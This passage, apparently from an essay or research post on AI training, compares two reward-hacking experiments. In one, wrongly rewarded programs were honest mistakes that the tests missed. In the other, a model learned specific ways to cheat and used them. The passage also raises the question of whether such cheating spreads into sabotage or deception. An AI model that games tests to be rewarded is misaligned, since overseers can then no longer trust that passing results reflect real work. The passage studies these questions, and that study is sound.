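The kind of exploit may matter even more than the scale. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts with mistakes the tests had missed, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had learned about specific ways to cheat and used them. If wider misbehaviour comes from rewarding a model for something it recognises as cheating, rewarding unnoticed mistakes might not cause it. Zhang measured programming ability and did not test for sabotage or deception, so the experiment cannot settle this.
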